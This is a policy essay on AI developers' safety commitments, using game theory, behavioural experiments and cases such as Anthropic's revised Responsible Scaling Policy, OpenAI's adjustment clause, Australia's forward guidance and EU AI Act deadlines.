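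Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose that provoking a neighbour would give an ally a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of starting a war in which it would lose 40. The ally would lose 5 on average, so it stays quiet. If a protector's help would cut the loss from war to 10, the ally would instead gain 4 on average. To deter it, the protector would have to leave it with a loss from war of more than about 23.

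President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State said that the United States might respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether it looked like part of an attack on Taiwan itself. This uncertainty gives an ally a reason to be careful, but it also gives the enemy an opportunity to advance in small steps. A clear guarantee removes that opportunity but makes the ally bolder.

If a hypothetical AI company, Larkfield, promised to pay for any damage its AI agents did to a customer's computer systems, customers would have less reason to limit what the agents could access. To keep customers careful, Larkfield could make them pay the first part of any loss, as insurers usually do.

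### Pausing alone

Whether a rival will exploit a pause depends on what the rival wants. Suppose Larkfield and a rival are each about to train a more dangerous model, and each can pause or race. Larkfield's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Larkfield races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the rival does better by racing whether Larkfield pauses or races, since 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If Larkfield binds itself to pause, the rival races and gets 4, while Larkfield gets 0 instead of 1.

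Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the lone racer would get all the blame for an accident.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Larkfield races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The rival now prefers to pause if Larkfield does. It will still race if it thinks Larkfield is less than 50% likely to pause, so two companies that both want a pause may race because they don't trust each other. In this game, usually called an assurance game, Larkfield's commitment removes the mistrust and both companies get 3.

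Larkfield may not know which game it is in. If both companies would otherwise race, Larkfield does better by pausing alone when the chance that the rival will follow is above one in three, because 3 times that chance is then more than 1. This counts only the companies' own gains, and the public might want Larkfield to pause even when the chance is lower.

### How could Larkfield tell?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. Once the leading firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, but a lasting joint pause that starts with the firms tied is not. When the danger is high, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and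 racing is not. When the danger is intermediate, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria, and a believable commitment could matter most in this range.

Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both make restraint more likely in this model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

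So Larkfield should find out how dangerous its rival thinks the next model is, and how much the rival expects to earn by being first. Asking the rival would not help much, because a rival that plans to race would gain from Larkfield's pause and so has a reason to say that it would pause too. Its willingness to let inspectors in is better evidence, because a company that wants a joint pause benefits from proving that it has stopped. Larkfield could also check whether the rival sped up its releases the last time a competitor was late.

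The events of late 2026 offer a partial test. Anthropic put off training its next model until January, and in November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused some internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies were dealing with safety problems of their own, and either might have slowed down anyway, so this is weak evidence that they were matching each other's restraint. The behavior of developers without such problems in the same months will be better evidence.

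### Do people follow a good example?

Many people match what others do even when it costs them money. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep each token or put it in a common pot that paid 0.4 tokens to every member. Each token contributed therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens and cost the contributor 0.6. The researchers asked all the students how much they would put in for each possible average contribution by the other three.

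Half the students gave more when the others gave more, but tended to give slightly less than the others did. Another 30% gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. About 14% increased their contributions until the others were giving roughly half their tokens, then cut back. When Fischbacher and Gächter repeated the exercise with 140 people in a study published in 2010, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. The monetary payoffs in the students' game were those of a prisoner's dilemma, but about half the students behaved as if it were an assurance game.

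Werner Güth and colleagues (2007) tested leading by example, in which one group member contributes first and the others see the amount before choosing their own. Groups with a leader contributed more than groups in which everyone chose at once, and the effect was stronger if the leader could exclude members. Yet when groups could decide whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to appoint one. Gächter and others found in 2012 that cooperative leaders expect more cooperation from their followers than selfish leaders do, partly because they assume other people are like themselves. A company full of people who worry about AI safety could easily make the same mistake about its competitors.

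These results are less encouraging for a race than for a common pot. If one person in a group of four free rides, the pot is smaller but the other contributions still do some good, whereas a single free rider among AI developers may take the lead. If Larkfield has four rivals and each has a 30% chance of being a free rider, there is a 76% chance that at least one is. Unlike students playing for small sums, companies answer to investors, which probably makes them less generous, but they also deal with each other for years and can retaliate.

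### Commitments backed by penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers compete for a large prize and can promise each other to be safe. A developer that takes precautions moves at speed 1. One that skips them moves faster, at 1.5 in the main example, but may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

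| Risk of disaster from cutting corners | Best for the two developers together | What copying leads to without commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cutting corners | Cutting corners |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Cutting corners |
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety |

Both of Larkfield's games appear in the middle row. If we ignore the small profits earned along the way and count the prize as 1 per round for a developer that wins it alone at normal speed, two safe developers share it and get 0.5 each. A developer that cuts corners against a safe one wins alone and gets 1.5 times its chance of avoiding disaster, which is more than 0.5 if the risk of disaster is below two thirds. Below that level of risk, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each would rather be safe if the other is, but copying still leads them to cut corners until the risk reaches 78%.

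Han and colleagues then let the developers agree in advance to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that refuses can cut corners without penalty, while one that accepts and then cuts corners loses speed. In one version, a developer that breaks the agreement slows from 1.5 to 0.5 and the partner that punishes it slows from 1 to 0.7, so the partner ends up faster. These agreements improved the outcome at every level of risk, including low risk, where penalizing everyone who cut corners would have slowed developers who were better off going fast.

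This model gives good support for mutual commitments but almost none for unilateral ones. In it, a developer that is willing to sign still cuts corners if the other refuses, so nobody can take advantage of it. The model also assumes that somebody can catch a developer that cheats and slow it down, which a regulator might be able to do but a competitor usually couldn't.

### Would AI companies exploit a pause?

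Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, thinks several developers not far behind the leaders would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. This was part of Anthropic's reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause. He doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry. In that game both sides prefer a joint pause to a race, but a company in third place might not, because a joint pause could keep it there. Karnofsky also thinks an offer to call off a race is more persuasive from the company that is winning it. He has not said which companies he means, which makes his claim hard to check.

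Some evidence suggests that rivals follow a good example. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. But publishing a policy requires little sacrifice, and governments at the Seoul summit were asking for them, so this doesn't show that the same companies would match a pause that lost them customers.

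A stronger argument for pausing alone is that it might persuade governments even if it doesn't persuade rivals. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have led to action on the wider problem. A pause would sink costs, in Fearon's terms, and a company that only wanted publicity would probably find a cheaper way to get it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, pausing alone would be worthwhile for Larkfield if it had more than a one in three chance of leading to a compulsory pause for both companies.

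Karnofsky expects the opposite in today's politics. A company may go a long time unable either to show that its model is safe or to convince anyone else that it is dangerous. If it paused during that time, it would look alarmist while its rivals raised more money. Williams and Freund agree that companies face a collective action problem, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They worry that companies which copied Anthropic's original policy will now copy its retreat.

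Neither side has an example of a leading developer stopping for a long time while the others were free to continue. Karnofsky is probably right that, with this many developers, at least one would take advantage of a pause lasting a year or more. A company gives up much less by delaying for a few weeks, and it could use the delay to find out how its rivals respond.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

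In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself some protection against careless rivals by announcing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also publicly admit the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

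The clause could discourage some exploitation. A rival that skips safeguards can release sooner and refuse fewer requests, but it gains less from this if OpenAI can relax its own safeguards in response. The rival would still keep part of its advantage, because OpenAI has promised to remain stricter. It also can't be sure that OpenAI would respond at all, since the clause permits an adjustment but doesn't require one.

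Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. It could spread one developer's low standard to others. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, and two companies with the same clause are at 8 and 7. Neither can use the other to justify lowering its safeguards very far, because it has to stay stricter than the other. But if a third developer releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards at 2, both companies could drop to 3 without breaking their commitments.

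The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it may not work when several companies apply it separately. Suppose the careless release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 5%. Five other developers then relax their safeguards, and each adds half a percentage point to that risk. Each could reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk to 7.5%.

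*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned that if companies count the systems they expect from competitors as part of the existing risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's clause is better in this respect because it requires a confirmed event instead of a forecast. But under another part of the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers are to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they decide whether safeguards are sufficient. That part doesn't require a public announcement, so a rival's carelessness could influence a decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

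OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decision on whether safeguards are sufficient. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework as a whole doesn't commit the company to any particular safeguards. If they are right, the clause matters less as a legal loophole than as a signal to other developers about what OpenAI considers acceptable.

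Such clauses can also become broader when a policy is revised. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to do so whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which is a much more ordinary event.

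OpenAI's clause may soon change too. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. If a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, the clause would face a much harder test, because customers could then switch to a less restricted product.

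## What happens when a pledge rests on a forecast that turns out wrong?

OpenAI wrote its clause in case a rival behaved badly. A pledge can also go wrong when rivals do nothing unusual, because its maker misjudged what conditions would be like when it came due. Keeping the pledge then has worse consequences than its maker expected, but dropping it may also do harm because other people have planned around it.

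Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is probably the best-documented case in AI. The company published it in September 2023, revised it three times, and on 24 February 2026 replaced it with a version that dropped the original central promise.

### What Anthropic promised

The first version sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Level 1 covered plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the leading models of the day, including Anthropic's Claude 2, which could provide some dangerous information but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe"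 to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Level 3 required much better security, enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights and even a government could do so only at significant expense. Before release, world-class experts also had to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying, and failing, to get seriously harmful help from the model.

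Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards weren't ready in time. It expected the Level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

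Anthropic was writing rules for systems that nobody had built, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore described only Level 3 in detail, and promised to define Level 4 before training a Level 3 model. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic expected most changes to be small.

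### How the way out grew wider

In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself very little room to use other developers as an excuse. It would use its "extreme emergency" exception only after consulting governments. In a footnote about ordinary competitors, it wrote that their models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

The second version, in October 2024, reversed this. As worded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a less careful competitor posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The company would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. This exception was in footnote 17, while the opening page still described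 a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
| October 2024 | The same | A competitor about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
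| February 2026 | To keep its existing protections, publish goals and risk assessments, and delay its most powerful models in two special cases | Losing a clear lead, or lacking strong evidence that its competitors were being safe |

Anthropic also loosened other terms. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between some tests to six months and gave up a fixed safety margin between the tests and the real danger. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each new level in advance. On 14 May 2025, the month it first applied Level 3 protections, it excluded more of its employees from the threats that Level 3 security had to withstand. It had a reason for each change. For example, it argued that the main danger at Level 3 was large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that got round the model's restrictions than through theft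 by an insider. But anyone relying on the 2023 text had to follow every revision to know how much of it still applied.

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 as an update to a "voluntary framework". The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by well-equipped governments is now one of the industry recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

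In place of the general promise to pause, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, on which it grades its own progress, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers. The first is when it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then match their safety measures before going on. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either case applies.

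Four smaller updates had followed by July 2026, none of which restored the original promise. In the April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause even when the policy didn't require it. Later changes let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and limited access to the fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees.

### What the pledge assumed

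Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the general idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the following month. In his account, several expectations turned out to be wrong or only partly right.

Anthropic needed tests that could show when a model had become dangerous. It planned to use warning signs that would appear a little before the real danger, but by October 2024 it had concluded that nobody could yet confidently measure the gap between the two. In May 2025 it applied Level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would cross early enough for people to prevent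 serious harm but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

Measuring a model's ability to do AI research was no easier. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had made the pledge depend on such tests even though its 2023 policy warned that evaluating these dangers was "fundamentally difficult".

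The forecast about regulation was more accurate. Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary practices would become a minimum legal standard if governments took the danger seriously. Williams and Freund note that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky says no regulation has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause in certain circumstances.

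Anthropic could partly influence whether this forecast came true. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes I.M.J. McInnis, who argued in reply to Karnofsky that AI companies help create political will through what they tell the public. McInnis thought Amodei had been doing the opposite by disparaging the idea of a pause. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for strong regulation. If they are right, the lack of regulation is a weaker excuse than, say, an unexpected technical obstacle would be.

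Anthropic was also too optimistic about security. In 2025 it still believed the safeguards it required were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It reached Level 3, at least as it then defined it. Level 4 would have meant protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought models might need that protection within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to provide it by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much.

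He cites a RAND study which found that its highest security level, SL5, was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. This only partly supports his argument, because Williams and Freund equate Anthropic's Level 4 security with SL4, one step below SL5. However, Anthropic expected that its most advanced research threshold might require more.

Karnofsky doubted from the start that companies could protect their models from governments if AI advanced very quickly. He went along with the goal because he expected companies to object to anything they couldn't do, and thought they could revise the policies later. He did not foresee that people would treat the policies as firm unilateral commitments, which made them very hard to revise.

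A pledge that depends on several forecasts can be a gamble even if each forecast looks reasonable. Suppose that in 2023 there was a 60% chance each that the tests would work well, that the safeguards would be ready in time, and that the law would hold competitors to the same rules. Anthropic could have kept its pledge fairly comfortably if the tests worked and at least one of the other two things happened. If the three were independent, the chance of that was 0.6 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), or about 50%.

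### What the pledge did while it lasted

Karnofsky gives the old policy the most credit for protection against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to ignore its restrictions. He believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic's models would have been less resistant to jailbreaks on questions that could help a novice make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate systems that check questions and answers for dangerous content, largely because the company had said it would need them.

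Besides inventing the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to build them into its products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the cloud companies that sold Claude to use the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Because Anthropic had publicly declared the goal, they knew its leaders supported it and that anyone who got in the way might have to explain why.

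The company also wrote a public report on why it believed it had met the Level 3 standard. Afterwards, when someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next edition. Karnofsky thinks the prospect of this kind of embarrassment motivated people more than the threat of a pause did. But he isn't sure that resistance to jailbreaks on this narrow set of subjects was worth the effort.

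The results for security were more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and build more protections, which Karnofsky thinks was good. But much of the work went into a few prominent measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems, which make it harder to steal a model's enormous weight files. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Employees also disagreed about whether Level 3 security had to stop a skilled engineer with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky worries more generally that people who find a safety rule unreasonable will work hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose.

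Level 4 seemed so far out of reach that it no longer motivated anyone. Anthropic could put money into projects that would probably fail, or it could improve its security gradually and hope it wouldn't have to meet the standard soon. If it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not that capable and that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

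The pressure on Larkfield depends on how close the safeguards are. Suppose that carrying on with a model that is over the line would cost Larkfield 80 on average, in accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. If the safeguards are nearly ready, declaring that the model has crossed the line means a short delay that costs 10. Larkfield then does better to declare it whenever the chance that the model is over the line is above 10/80, or 12.5%. If the safeguards are years away and the delay would cost 60, Larkfield does better to keep quiet unless that chance is above 75%. The tougher requirement therefore gives Larkfield a reason to look for doubt about whether the model has crossed the line, even though the model and the evidence are the same.

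This fits the little we know about Anthropic, which applied Level 3 protections when they were ready, without waiting for proof of danger. But its judgement on Opus 4.6 is a poor example of the pressure. Crossing that threshold would have required only Level 3 security and a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and led the rewrite, so he has a reason to make the old policy look worse than it was. Outsiders can't check his claim that the pressure never changed a decision. But admitting the pressure doesn't make Anthropic look good, so that part of his account is easier to believe. Nobody can observe how well Anthropic would have guarded against jailbreaks without the policy.

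### Was it ever binding?

Many of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called it "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it. He wanted Anthropic to answer for making a promise it could not keep, and for the advantages it got from people who believed that promise.

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his sailors bind him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka also points to written comments by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused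 the critic of not having read the policy.

Hubinger has since said that he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, agrees that Habryka's example takes Hubinger's words out of context. But he concedes that in 2023 and 2024 much of the policy's text and many employees, himself included, made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, though he points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

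Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, asked what the company had gained from that impression. He thought Anthropic and its employees had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. He thought they might also have used it to attract investors, but couldn't confirm this.

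Thomas agrees that the policy played some part in recruitment, though he thinks a different impression, that Anthropic would not push forward the most advanced AI, mattered more. He rejects the argument about regulation. He says voluntary commitments were supposed to make similar laws more likely by showing that the commitments worked, and that finding out very precise rules worked badly before they became compulsory was partly a success. We don't know what governments would have done without the companies' promises, so it is hard to say who is right. If strict regulation was possible in 2023 and is not possible now, losing that chance would be the most serious harm from relying on the policy, and Anthropic could not undo it by apologising.

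Some critics argue more broadly that if Anthropic can rewrite a commitment whenever it becomes too burdensome, it was never a commitment. thezvi thinks the company now has only "statements of intent", and Habryka wants it to stop using the word "committed". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said that he had never believed in the policy and asked others to notice that he had been right. Several people recalled the earlier assurances about not pushing the frontier, which also had not held.

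Karnofsky replies that the company could not revise the policy at will, because revising it took a year of hard work. That burden was real, and it suggests that the old policy worked rather like a fine. Anthropic met the Level 3 requirements because doing so was easier than facing the embarrassment of falling short, but it preferred that embarrassment to meeting the Level 4 requirements. Schelling's account of weak commitments would have predicted both decisions.

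A harder disagreement is over how people should react to such changes. Karnofsky wants them to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. But that presumption was almost the only thing enforcing the policy. As thezvi points out, people enforce a voluntary commitment by getting angry with whoever breaks it. If nobody minded, a company would have no reason to keep an inconvenient pledge, so people would have no reason to believe it.

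How much trust a company should lose for breaking a pledge depends on whether a trustworthy company would have broken it too. Suppose that half of all companies are reliable and keep 90% of their costly pledges, while the other half keep only 20%. People who know nothing else about a company should expect it to keep its next pledge 55% of the time. If it breaks one, the chance that it is reliable drops to 11%, and people should expect it to keep the next one only 28% of the time. Now suppose the pledge's assumptions failed so badly that even a reliable company would have dropped it half the time. Then the chance that the company is reliable drops only to 38%, and people should still expect it to keep an ordinary pledge 47% of the time. The experiments on presidents who back down for a good reason are consistent with this.

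Anthropic's later behaviour is better evidence than either side's arguments. In his post about the rewrite, thezvi promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever took a long pause that significantly hurt the company. A delay of a few weeks would be weak evidence, because Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required a pause of years.

### Keep it, escape it or drop it

Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had in 2026. The first was to keep the pledge and pause when its safeguards fell short, which the company believed would make it fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. The second was to keep the pledge but use the escape clause when the time came, which would have given the company an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the danger, even if this wasn't true. The third was to drop the pledge, explain why, and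 offer something else in return. Williams and Freund prefer the third because they think honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep.

They disliked the update at first, mainly because dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally and explain its reasons for going ahead. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and usually decides what to leave out of the public reports. They think it could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

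Karnofsky considered keeping the old text and publishing the new plan as what Anthropic would do if it ever used the escape clause. He decided against it partly because employees would have had two incompatible sets of goals. He also expected that nobody would be alarmed when Anthropic used the clause, and that other companies would learn they could abandon a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Even thezvi thinks it was more honest for Anthropic to change the policy in advance than to wait until a dangerous model was ready.

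Leaving the old policy early also had a drawback. Under that policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if it found that a competitor was being careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if it finds that its competitors are being careful, or that it is well ahead. With perfect information, the two approaches might often lead to the same result. But companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so Anthropic will often keep the safeguards it starts with, which are now weaker.

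The world also lost a possible warning. Chris Painter of METR approved of the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually without ever reaching a point that alarms everyone. A public breach of a clear line might at least have drawn some attention. Karnofsky doubts it would have, given how ambiguous the evidence has been so far.

The comparison of the three options also starts only in 2026, by which time all of them were bad because Anthropic had made a promise in 2023 that sounded unconditional. If it had explained prominently that it would pause only if its competitors did the same, fewer people would have accused it of breaking its word, but the promise would also have impressed fewer people.

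### When the public hears a forecast as a promise

Australia's central bank had the same trouble, though the conditions on its statement were much easier to find. Central banks often tell the public what they expect to do with interest rates, which is called forward guidance. People who expect borrowing to stay cheap are more willing to borrow and spend now, which helps in a recession.

In November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its main interest rate to 0.1% and said it did not expect to raise it for at least three years. Its condition for raising the rate was that inflation be sustainably between 2% and 3%. From early 2021, it forecast that this condition would not be met until 2024 at the earliest.

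The forecast was badly wrong. In November 2020 the bank expected underlying inflation, which leaves out the most extreme price changes, to be about 1.5% in 2022, and unemployment to be about 6% at the end of that year. By March 2022 underlying inflation was 3.7% and unemployment was about 4%. The bank started raising its rate in May 2022 and had brought it to 3.1% by December. On a variable-rate mortgage of A$500,000, an increase of three percentage points adds about A$15,000 a year in interest.

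Strictly speaking, the bank broke no promise, since it had always said its decision would depend on inflation. But many borrowers had heard that rates would not rise until 2024. The bank's review of its forward guidance, published in November 2022, found that the date had drawn attention away from the conditions, and that much of the public discussion had treated the date as a commitment. The same month, the bank's governor, Philip Lowe, told a parliamentary committee he was sorry if people had acted on what the bank said and now regretted it.

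The bank had also supported its guidance by buying government bonds from March 2020 to hold the interest rate on three-year bonds at a chosen level, which by 2021 was 0.1%. This made the guidance more believable, but it also tied the bank more tightly to its forecast. When inflation came in higher than expected in October 2021, investors concluded that rates would rise sooner and sold the bonds. The bank would have had to buy enormous quantities to hold its target. Instead, it stopped defending the target and formally dropped it a few days later. In a review published in June 2022, the bank acknowledged that its exit had been disorderly and had damaged its reputation.

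The bank decided that its future guidance would usually describe the economic conditions it was looking for instead of giving dates, and that at times it might give no guidance at all. It also resolved to think more about what it would do if events differed greatly from its main forecast. In 2020 it had worried mostly about a slow recovery and thought too little about a fast one.

The Reserve Bank and Anthropic both benefited when people took their statements as firm. Guidance encourages borrowing only if people believe it, and Anthropic's policy reassured potential recruits only if they thought the company would keep to it. An organisation that benefits in this way has little reason to correct people who trust it too much, until the forecast fails and the conditions start to matter. The bank at least repeated its condition in its public statements, whereas Anthropic put its main exception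 in a footnote.

Many of the AI researchers and policy experts who read Anthropic's policy misjudged it after talking to the people who had written it, even though they may have been harder to mislead than mortgage borrowers. Clearer drafting would not have been enough if employees kept describing the policy as binding.

### Deadlines set before the standards existed

Governments can make the same mistake in law. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gave companies until 2 August 2026 to meet its rules on many high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. They had another year for AI built into products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act left much of the practical detail to technical standards that European standards bodies had not yet written. Lawmakers were in effect forecasting that the standards would be ready in time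 for companies to use them.

An amending law postponed the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

Keeping the original date would have forced companies to comply with rules whose details they had to guess. Postponing it left job applicants and others without the new protections for sixteen more months. It also penalised companies that had prepared on time, since they may have to redo some of the work when the standards are published, while companies that waited saved money. Both groups now have less reason to hurry before December 2027.

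## How can the value of keeping options open be weighed against the value of a commitment?

The European Union could have avoided moving its deadlines by waiting to set them until the technical standards were ready. But companies would then have had even less reason to prepare, and the standards bodies less reason to hurry. Anyone who makes a pledge faces the same tradeoff, because they give others something to rely on but lose the chance to decide later with better information.

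### What is it worth to wait?

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that people who compare only average outcomes will make too many irreversible decisions. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

Suppose a road is worth 60, and the forest it would replace is equally likely to turn out to be worth 20 or 90, an average of 55. Based on that average, the government should build now, for an expected gain of 5. But suppose it could learn the forest's value by studying it for a year, and the delay would reduce the road's value by 10. If the forest is worth 20, the government builds late and gains 60 − 10 − 20 = 30. If the forest is worth 90, the government keeps it and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 15 on average, three times as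 much as building now.

Even a government that is indifferent to risk benefits from waiting, because it can still build the road later but can't restore an old forest once it's cut down.

Waiting is not worthwhile in this example if the delay costs more than 30 or if the study would reveal nothing. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing when the ignorance cannot be resolved. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that people who delay sometimes miss the moment when acting would have helped.

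Sometimes waiting is the irreversible choice. A government can lift a pollution limit later, but it can't revive a lake that died while officials were studying the question. An AI company keeps its options open by delaying the release of a model's weights, because it can still publish them later but can't recall them once outsiders have copied them. Delaying security improvements is riskier than making them, because thieves may take the weights in the meantime. A negotiator who waits may also find that the other side has committed itself first.

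### Why sensible officials may still need rules

The classic case for rules holds even when officials are competent and unselfish. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Suppose the houses would be worth 10 to their owners, a flood would cause 15 in damage, and a levee would cost taxpayers 12.

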